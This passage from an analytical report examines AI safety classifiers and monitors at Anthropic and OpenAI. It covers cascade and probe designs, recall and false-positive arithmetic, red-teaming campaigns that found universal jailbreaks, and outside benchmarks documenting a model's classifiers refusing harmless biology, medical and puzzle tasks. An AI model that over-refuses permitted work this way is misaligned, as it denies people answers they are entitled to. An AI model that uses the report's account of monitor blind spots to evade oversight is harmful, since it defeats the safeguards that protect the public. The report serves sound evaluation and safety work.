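In the third system, a two-stage design, a small exchange classifier escalates about 10% of traffic to a larger one that uses about three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system uses an average of $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$ units, compared with 3 for running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

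The system refuses only if both stages flag the exchange. Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first stage, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ those of the second stage on the exchanges that reach it. Then

$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = f_1 f_2$$

Suppose the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The cascade then has a recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The second stage can correct a false flag from the first, but it never receives an exchange that the first stage missed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. They set the second threshold so that the larger, second-stage classifier would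 flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own.

#### The probe ensemble

In the fourth system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. The probe computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations, which Claude produces anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

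$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe logit of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of harm. If the larger classifier's logit is −5 (under 1%), the combined logit is −0.6, or about 35%. If the classifier's logit is −1 (27%), the combined logit is 1.2, or about 77%. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only if its own logit is low enough. In the plain cascade, the second stage alone determines whether to refuse an escalated exchange.

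Combining the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's helps because the two models make different mistakes. On attack attempts, their scores correlated less with each other than the scores of two ordinary classifiers did. By itself, the probe caught almost as many attacks as the Haiku classifier but flagged benign scientific requests more often, so combining the scores is especially useful to scientists.

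#### Results

The table gives each system's refusal rate on production traffic and red-teaming results. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Refusal rate | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
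|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The fourth system refuses about 140 more queries per million than the two-stage cascade. Its main advantage is that it costs about an eighth as much to run.

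Cunningham and colleagues measured the fourth system in a shadow deployment, which means running it on real traffic without letting its verdicts affect users. It ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. (An appendix to the paper attributes all four refusal rates to the first week after deployment, which doesn't fit a month in shadow mode. The caption may be loose, or there may have been two measurements.)

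### Is 0.05% an improvement on 0.38%?

Cunningham and colleagues report a new flag rate of 0.05%, which they call substantially lower than the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Most of this apparent improvement came from something other than the new architecture, since the 2025 design refuses only 0.073% of production traffic in their table.

One reason is that the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. If each conversation contains ten queries, a rate of 0.05% per query could affect anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5% of conversations. That range includes the older figure of 0.38%, so the difference in units could in principle explain the whole improvement.

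The thresholds also changed. The older system could add up to 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on WildChat conversations, while Anthropic set the later input, output and exchange classifiers to refuse 0.1% of them. A tighter limit reduces refusals on live traffic regardless of the classifier's design.

Other differences make the newer figure, 0.05%, look worse than it should next to the older 0.38%. The newer figure includes queries that Claude would have refused anyway, while the older one counts only refusals beyond Claude's own. The older system also screened only for chemical weapons. The newer one covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too, which gives it more chances to flag a harmless question.

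Anthropic's classifiers very probably refuse fewer harmless requests than they did in early 2025, since the refusal rate is low on every later system. But dividing 0.38 by 0.05 doesn't show that the problem became nearly eight times smaller. To measure how much it shrank, Anthropic would have to run both generations on the same conversations and count refusals the same way.

### OpenAI's monitors

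OpenAI's published figures measure recall and precision on test sets, so they complement Anthropic's counts of refusals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives test results for the two-tier biology monitor on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. A topical classifier forwards anything that concerns biology to a reasoning model, which checks it against OpenAI's list of biological threats.

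In February 2026, OpenAI built a similar monitor for cybersecurity around GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming.

| Classifier | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, topical classifier | Resembles production traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology, reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cybersecurity, topical classifier | Resembles production traffic | Over 90% | Not reported |
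| Cybersecurity, reasoning monitor on prompts | Deliberately difficult | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity, reasoning monitor on responses | Deliberately difficult | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The topical classifiers have a different job from the reasoning monitors. Their recall is the share of all biology or cybersecurity content, most of it harmless, that they pass on. OpenAI set their thresholds to reach a recall of at least 95% for biology and 90% for cybersecurity. Anthropic instead limits false positives first and then maximises recall.

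False flags in the first tier only add work for the second. The first tier flags about 1.3 items for every biology item (recall divided by precision, or $0.960/0.737$). If 5% of traffic concerned biology, the reasoning monitor would have to read about 6.5% of all traffic.

Multiplying the recall of the two tiers gives a rough estimate of the whole monitor's recall, about 80% for biology prompts and at least 70% for cybersecurity prompts. These estimates may be too low. A request for help with a bioweapon is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average question that touches on biology, so the first tier may miss fewer than 4% of the dangerous requests.

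The figures for the reasoning monitors are hard to apply to live traffic. OpenAI tested them on successful attacks that an earlier version had missed and on borderline cases, with labels from experts in each field. Recall should be higher on plain harmful requests than on these attacks. Precision could be higher or lower on live traffic, where harmless items are less confusing than those in the test but far more common.

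#### Three wrong flags for every right one

About three of every four flags on responses in the cybersecurity test were wrong (24.1% precision). OpenAI accepts this because it wants to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and it can tolerate the wrong flags because a flag doesn't always lead to a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, high-risk traffic goes to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills, and the company expects the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

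OpenAI lists the monitor's limited precision among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, because false positives give automated systems and human reviewers more to check and can delay the discovery of malicious users. Lowering the classifier's threshold could therefore raise its recall but slow down the reviewers who act on its flags.

Some unwanted flags are policy mismatches. OpenAI's policy classifies complex exploitation techniques and automated searches for vulnerabilities as "high-risk dual use", meaning they can help both attackers and defenders. A security consultant who tests a client's network with permission does this kind of work. If the monitor flags her, the flag is correct under OpenAI's policy, but she still loses time. Users who often do such work can keep their access to the advanced capabilities by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

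According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with this level of cybersecurity protection. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. For GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which presumably read the model's internal activations as Anthropic's probes do.

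### What red teaming measures

Neither company has published a false-negative rate for live traffic with these figures. They rely instead on red teaming, mainly to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most forbidden questions in a subject.

This focus exists because one missed message rarely gives someone a weapon. OpenAI expects that causing severe biological harm would take weeks or months of persistent questions. If a monitor had only 50% recall and its errors were independent, someone who asked 20 forbidden questions would have about one chance in a million of avoiding every flag. But the errors are not independent when an attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same jailbreak can be used for all 20 questions.

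#### The 2025 programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype and estimate that 183 actively participated. Participants tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Apart from the result caused by the software bug, no report contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

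Anthropic also replayed a sample of the participants' queries with different parts of the system switched on, and measured how many produced an answer that counted as harmful.

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with its normal safety training | about 14% |
| Claude with the input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with both classifiers | 0.5% |

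Of the queries, 14% worked on Claude alone and 0.5% still worked with both classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers missed about one in 28 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is the closest thing to a false-negative rate in the results, and it applies only to this group's attacks. Most of the queries would have failed on any model, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much to avoid being blocked, so the 0.5% success rate does not mean that the classifiers have a recall of 99.5%.

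#### Discovery rates

Cunningham and colleagues report vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which adjusts for how much red teaming each system received. The rate counts attack methods rather than missed messages, so 0.005 per thousand does not mean a false-negative rate of 0.0005%. A participant may get hundreds of harmful messages through while developing one method, and these count as a single vulnerability. The denominator also includes harmless queries, since Anthropic counts every query from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%.

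The counts are also too small to rank the systems reliably. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries gives a 95% interval from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all four systems. If the first and fourth systems were equally hard to break, the fourth would still have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance.

For the third and fourth systems, Anthropic also raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the fourth system's low rate is somewhat better evidence of robustness than the count alone would be. The classifiers also guarded different versions of Claude.

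#### Who does the looking

Red-teaming results depend heavily on the participants' skill. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, nobody found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Results for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor also depended on the attackers' skill. OpenAI's red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all the test requests, or one per 229 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak succeeded about 78% of the time on a set of forbidden requests from OpenAI. OpenAI observed that skilled groups tended to succeed faster, while less skilled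 groups spent longer and reported no universal jailbreaks. A low discovery rate may therefore mean either that a system is strong or that the best attackers didn't take part.

#### Looking for individual misses

In a second campaign, OpenAI asked red teamers to find any content that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports. Experts confirmed 132 of these as misses, or about one per 16 hours. These figures don't give a false-negative rate, because OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful items the red teamers tried.

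OpenAI confirmed a report only if two experts agreed that the content broke the policy, so some of the 147 unconfirmed reports probably reflect disagreement about what the policy prohibits. OpenAI has also revised the policy since the campaign. Some of the 132 confirmed misses might be allowed under the new version, and the monitor might now miss content that the old version permitted.

The same kind of search can turn up false positives. Red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent was unnecessarily cautious about safe biology. Nobody had asked them to test a representative set of harmless questions, so their reports can't be used to estimate how often over-refusal occurs.

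### The unknown miss rate

Measuring the false-negative rate on live traffic would require finding harmful exchanges that no classifier flagged. Developers can't calculate it from the flag rate. If a system flags 500 of a million queries (0.05%) and half of those flags are correct, it has caught 250 harmful queries but could have missed almost any number of others.

| Harmful queries flagged | Harmful queries missed | Recall | Flag rate |
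|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 91% | 0.05% |
| 250 | 250 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 9% | 0.05% |

Developers could measure misses directly by having people read a random sample of unflagged queries. If reviewers read 100,000 and found nothing harmful, the developers could conclude with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most about 30 harmful queries per million and that its recall is at least 89%. This would take a lot of work and require reviewers to read many private conversations.

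With a cascade, reviewers can find some of the misses by reading fewer queries. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, about 54,500 of the million queries reach the second stage and pass it. If reviewers read 5,000 of these and found nothing harmful, the second stage would be missing at most about 33 harmful queries per million total. This is nearly the same bound with a twentieth of the reading, but it doesn't cover harmful queries that the probe never escalated, which reviewers could find only by sampling the other 94.5% of traffic.

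Red-team results can't establish recall on live traffic either, because nobody knows how closely the red teamers' attacks resemble the harmful requests in that traffic. Most people who ask for something dangerous may ask for it directly, in which case recall would be much higher on live traffic than on the attacks. But a few skilled attackers may account for most of the danger, and their requests are also the hardest for human reviewers to recognise. If reviewers overlook an attack that the classifier also missed, the estimate of recall will be too high.

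## Claude Fable 5: the developer's figures and outside measurements

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that kept it from answering many questions about biology and computer security. The company published figures showing that the classifiers rarely intervened. Academics, benchmark makers and one pseudonymous tester sent the model harmless questions and counted the refusals. The published rates range from under 5% to 100%, but most of them don't contradict each other.

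### Anthropic's account

At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier raises a flag, Fable falls back to another Claude model (Opus 4.8 at first, Opus 5 by August) and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), the company deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". The announcement sorts biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign. Anthropic wants to block the first two. It also blocks very likely benign requests as a safety margin, to miss fewer dangerous ones. At launch, this margin covered nearly all of biology.

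To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

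The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including the ones Anthropic still wants. If the new classifier catches everything it should, at most 15 of every 100 biology fallbacks under the launch classifier concerned content that Anthropic still means to block, so the launch classifier's precision in biology was 15% or lower by the August policy.

For Fable 5.1, which followed in September, Anthropic claimed 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity.

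### The first outside tests

The earliest outside figures, from June, are in the pseudonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, unreviewed test. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, an exam-style test, through Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of the same questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 (of 15) |
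|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions asked how natural selection acts on tall giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% (43 of 120 questions) mostly reflects the choice of subjects, so the rates for single subjects are more useful, though still rough. If the 15 biology questions were a random sample, the true block rate for biology could be as low as 82%. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasises, but with 15 questions in each subject a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

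A much larger test followed in July. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on eight medical benchmarks through the companies' APIs. They asked each question once, marked the answers against a fixed key and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Material | Refused by Fable 5 |
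|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Rare diseases to diagnose from a list of symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
| PathVQA | Microscope images of tissue | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Summaries of medical research | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board questions | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |

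All 1,945 refusals came from these six benchmarks, so Fable 5 refused no questions on the other two, which test radiology. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark.

On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused came from Step 1, the preclinical part of the medical licensing exam, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. These shares imply that it refused about 30% of the preclinical questions and 3% of the rest, which focus more on patient care.

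On RareBench, by contrast, Fable 5 refused almost everything. The original prompt told the model to act as a clinical decision support system. Okonkwo and colleagues replaced it with a plain request for likely diagnoses and reran the 1,115 refused cases, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. In this second run, it refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders in children, but only 48.8% of those from a collection in which the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same collection, it answered two and refused one. (The paper attributes the 99.7% and 48.8% rates to the original prompt, but the refusals implied by the rates for all the collections total 1,011, which matches the second run.)

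### Under 5% of sessions and all of one subject

A flag rate for all traffic is an average over subjects. If subject $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of sessions and the classifiers intervene in a share $f_i$ of those sessions, then

$$\text{overall fallback rate} = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

A rate of 100% in one subject therefore barely affects the average if few people ask about that subject. The example below uses the June probe's rates for three subjects and invented traffic shares.

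| Subject of the session | Sessions | Rate of fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Medicine | 300 | 53% | 160 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.2% | 415 |

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions have no fallback, but a biology student never gets an answer from Fable 5. If every biology session triggered a fallback, biology must have made up less than 5% of sessions.

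The average fallback rate can also fall because affected users stop choosing Fable 5. A biologist who gets Opus's answer every time has little reason to keep selecting Fable 5. If she stops, her sessions are no longer counted, and the rate falls without any change to the classifier.

August's 85% cut applied only to biology-related fallbacks, so its effect on the total depends on biology's share. If the first three rows all count as biology-related, the cut takes their 320 fallbacks down to 48 and the total from 415 to 143, a 66% drop. If biology had caused only a quarter of all fallbacks, the same cut would have lowered the total by 21%. The cut was also uneven within biology. Anthropic relaxed the boundary for school and health questions but kept it for virology, so a virologist may have noticed no change.

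### Harmless text flagged as a cyber risk

Anthropic has not said that the cyber classifiers have a margin that covers a whole subject, and the June probe found no blocks on computer security questions. But several benchmarks unrelated to hacking triggered refusals.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested models on short strings of zeros and ones. In the induction task, a hidden program turns each input into an output, and the model must predict the output for a new input. Refusals lowered Fable 5's score by about 16%. When Opus 4.8 answered the queries Fable 5 refused, their combined accuracy was 0.92, level with the best in the study. Opus 5, which has its own filters, refused every induction query, including all 27 in a pilot.

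Two benchmarks tested both versions of Fable, so they offer a check on Anthropic's 60% claim. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) required models to predict what a program, a game or a customer-service system would return after a given action. Nearly all the refusals came from Anthropic's cyber safeguards. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hid logic puzzles, such as one about which crate belongs to whom, in invented letters, receipts and logbooks.

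| Share of items refused | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobeBench, 1,632 items | 80.2% | 40.9% | 64.0% | 41.4% |
| EnigmaForge, 600 puzzles | 34.3% | 97.5% | 29.3% | At most 1.5% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, refusals fell by 49% on GlobeBench, not far from the 60% Anthropic claims. On EnigmaForge they nearly tripled, from 206 to 585. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because a classifier can improve on average and still get worse on one style of writing, but it shows that customers can't assume a 60% drop on their own prompts. The EnigmaForge blocks may also have come from a classifier other than the cyber one, although prompts about crates and tide tables are no closer to biology than to cybersecurity.

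The form of the text seems to matter more than its meaning. Eisner presented some puzzles as stories and others in formal notation, and Opus 5 refused all 120 of the formal ones but answered many of the stories. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Fable 5.1 refused none of the prompts with forty digits when the digits ran together, but 44% when spaces separated them. These refusals were labeled "cyber". Since the answers were the same in both versions, the classifier was probably reacting to the prompt. Re-checks in November produced no refusals, so Anthropic may have retuned the classifier.

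*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers models a choice between a sure gain and a gamble. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure gain came first. Opus 5 refused none of the calls in that study.

Other tests produced hardly any blocks. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models from several companies on office tasks such as approving a payment or sharing a customer record. Each suspicious request was paired with a legitimate version. In early November, vendors' filters stopped 10 of 13,500 runs. None of the ten involved a legitimate version, and eight were attempts at a single item about leaking secrets. The only Claude models tested were Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the results give no rate for Fable, but they suggest that Anthropic's newer filters don't block ordinary office work. The filters also let most of the suspicious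 requests through, but few should count as misses, because paying an unverified supplier isn't the kind of harm a cyber classifier is meant to detect.

Other providers have this problem too. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), two of six providers, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected long prompts made of ordinary Wikipedia text. Moonshot's filter blocked seven of eight games that used 1,024 articles. The error message didn't identify the offending passage, and tracing the block to particular triggers took 105 API calls.

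### What filters do to a benchmark score

Most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a filter blocks a share $\rho$ of the items and the model gets a share $a$ of the others right, the published score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\rho)\,a$$

Fable 5 scored 7.3% on GlobeBench and Fable 5.1 scored 21.6%, but nearly all of the increase probably came from the filter blocking fewer items. Each version was correct on about 37% of the items it answered (119 of 323 for Fable 5 and 353 of 964 for Fable 5.1). They answered different items, so the similarity may be partly luck.

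The effect on rankings is just as large. On EnigmaForge, Fable 5 came 23rd of 25 models in recovering the facts of each puzzle, with an average score of 0.625. When each model's unanswered puzzles are excluded, it averages 0.954 and comes fourth. Fable 5.1 came last, although all 14 of the answers it gave were good. Eisner argues that a leaderboard partly measures which prompts get past the filter when it scores refusals as failures.

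Leaving refusals out also has a drawback, because it would favor a model whose filter blocked the hardest questions. That doesn't seem to have happened much here. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused or got wrong 258 questions, and the other three models each answered the same 215 of these correctly, so most of the refused questions were easy. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, found no clear link between Fable 5's refusals and task difficulty, as measured by the scores of eight other models. The refusal rate was 49% on the easiest fifth of tasks, lower in the middle and 50% on the hardest fifth.

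Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of *DISCERN*'s 32 families and none in 16 others. A score based only on the tasks it answered therefore leaves out 12 families and doesn't measure performance on the full benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues overreach slightly when they compare Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all questions. A fair comparison would score every model on the same questions.

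A third method is to let the fallback model answer whatever Fable 5 refuses, as in *DISCERN* and in Ozelim and Zenil's work. This comes closest to what someone using Anthropic's app gets. Counting refusals as failures measures what a customer gets from an API that returns nothing when Fable 5 refuses, and scoring only the answered items is the best guide to the model's ability. A benchmark can report all three scores from the same set of answers, plus one run of the fallback model on the refused items.

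### Errors, the safety margin and the stated scope

Few of these refusals protected anyone, but not all of them were classifier errors. A flag was an error only if Anthropic did not want the classifier to flag that kind of content at the time.

| Refused material | Anthropic's policy at the time | Kind of flag |
|---|---|---|
| School biology in June | Block almost all biology | Safety margin |
| RareBench cases in July | Block almost all biology | Safety margin |
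| Protein tasks in *DISCERN* | Block dual-use biology, including molecular design | Probably correct, but a policy mismatch for researchers |
| Spaced digits, bit strings and crate puzzles | No stated reason to block them | Error |

The giraffe question was harmless, but the classifier did what Anthropic had built it to do. Its result on the forty digits was plainly an error, because no sensible policy would allow a string of digits and forbid the same digits with spaces.

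Anthropic's August announcement uses "false positive" in two senses. It first defines false positives as flags on content outside the classifier's scope, but later includes flags on content inside the safety margin, which Anthropic had deliberately put in scope. The launch classifier may have been quite accurate in biology by the first definition, but most of its biology flags were wrong by the second.

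Okonkwo and colleagues also describe a gap between what Anthropic said the classifier covered and what it actually covered. They understood the stated scope as dual-use content that could help an attacker, such as predicting how a mutation affects a virus's shell. Routine questions about metabolic disease don't fit that description. They concluded that either the classifier was blocking content far outside its stated scope or an undisclosed safeguard was active, but they couldn't tell which. Anthropic's August statement that the classifier was built to block almost all biology mostly settles the question, since such a classifier would block a list of genetic symptoms.

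Under a policy of blocking almost all biology, Fable 5 refused 99% of the rare disease cases and about 3% of the more clinical licensing questions. The policy does not explain this difference, and a doctor who had read it could not have predicted either figure.

The promised fallback was also missing from the API test. All 1,945 refusals listed Fable 5 as the responding model, and most of those the study describes in detail were empty. In 39 cases, the system cut off a response that already contained substantial clinical reasoning, so a classifier was evidently checking answers as well as prompts. API customers could set up a fallback themselves, as Ozelim and Zenil's combined system shows, but those without one got a refusal where an app user would have got an answer from Opus.

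### Safeguards that users could not see

All of these tests depend on knowing when a classifier has intervened. Fable 5 also had safeguards on requests about AI development. At first Anthropic did not show users when these took effect, but it later reversed that decision.

One clear advantage of hiding a safeguard is that attackers have to judge from the answer alone whether a prompt failed. If they see a notice, they can keep rewording the prompt until the notice stops appearing.

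Hidden safeguards also keep this information from honest testers. With visible flags, a tester can measure a 10% flag rate to within about six percentage points using 100 harmless requests. If a hidden safeguard instead affects 10% of requests and lowers the share of good answers on those from 80% to 60%, the overall share falls from 80% to 78%. A tester would need to send about 6,500 requests to the guarded model and as many to an unguarded copy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Most outsiders can't get an unguarded copy.

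Hidden safeguards also make errors harder to report. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a small language model can't tell a false positive from an ordinary mistake, so she doesn't know to report it to Anthropic. Benchmark makers would see no refusals to correct for, so they would record the poor answers as a lack of ability.

The refusals of Opus 5.5 in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* were visible but came with no explanation, so nobody outside Anthropic could find out why the order of two options mattered.

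### How wide the boundary should be

Anthropic justifies the wide boundary first by the size of the possible harm. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone building a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful requests are also hard to recognise, because legitimate research uses the same steps. Scientists grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as this kind of research.

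Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The update came about two months after the launch, which fits that estimate. Programmers and lawyers could use Fable 5 during those two months, and biologists were no worse off than if Anthropic had held the model back.

Critics object that the boundary covered a lot of ordinary work. The June probe describes Fable 5 as largely unusable for tutoring, coursework and discussing scientific papers in the affected subjects. In Claude Code, a block appeared as an error, and one error could halt a longer job shared by several AI agents. Okonkwo and colleagues found that rewording didn't help much, since the plainer prompt recovered only 9% of the refused cases.

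The blocks served as a safety margin, even though Opus 4.8 answered all 15 school biology questions. Anthropic didn't think the giraffe question was dangerous, but it didn't trust the classifier to separate such questions from disguised dangerous ones, so blocking everything was the safe choice until it did.

The better objection is that the harm from a false alarm depends on what follows the flag. If a good answer from Opus makes a false alarm a tenth as harmful as a refusal, the cost rule from the threshold experiments allows a threshold about ten times lower. That supports a very wide margin in Anthropic's app, but not on an API that returns an empty response, where the customer bears the full harm of a refusal.

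None of this justifies the cyber refusals on digits and puzzles. A safety margin is useful when the blocked content is close to something dangerous, and forty digits with spaces do not seem to be.

### Missed harm after the August update

Anthropic said in its August announcement that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not give a miss rate.

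The miss rate in biology is very unlikely to have fallen. A classifier that flags almost every biology question misses almost no harmful ones, even if it is poor at telling them from harmless ones. Once it lets most questions through, its recall depends on how well it can tell them apart.

Suppose users send 10,000 biology questions, 10 of them dangerous, and the old classifier flags 9,800. An 85% cut leaves 1,470 flags. These include all 10 dangerous questions if the new classifier is very good, but only one or two if it picks questions at random. The 85% figure is therefore compatible with a recall of either 100% or 15%. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling benign from dual-use requests. This is plausible after retraining on detailed exceptions, but a count of fallbacks can't confirm it.

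The outside tests don't fill the gap, because they used harmless material to check for false positives. The closest thing to evidence is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), in which 2.7% of attack attempts succeeded on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, while the share of attempts that got any answer rose from 56% to 76%. Both figures would be expected to rise if looser filters let more harm through. But nobody has audited these verdicts at scale, the published rates don't isolate biology, and Fable 5.1 is a different model, so the rise can't be attributed to the August update.

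Outsiders would struggle to measure the miss rate in biology because they would need truly dangerous requests, experts to label them, and Anthropic's permission to send them. Anthropic already has both classifiers and could run them on the same expert-labelled requests. Publishing the two recall figures would show any loss of recall from the 85% cut without releasing the requests.
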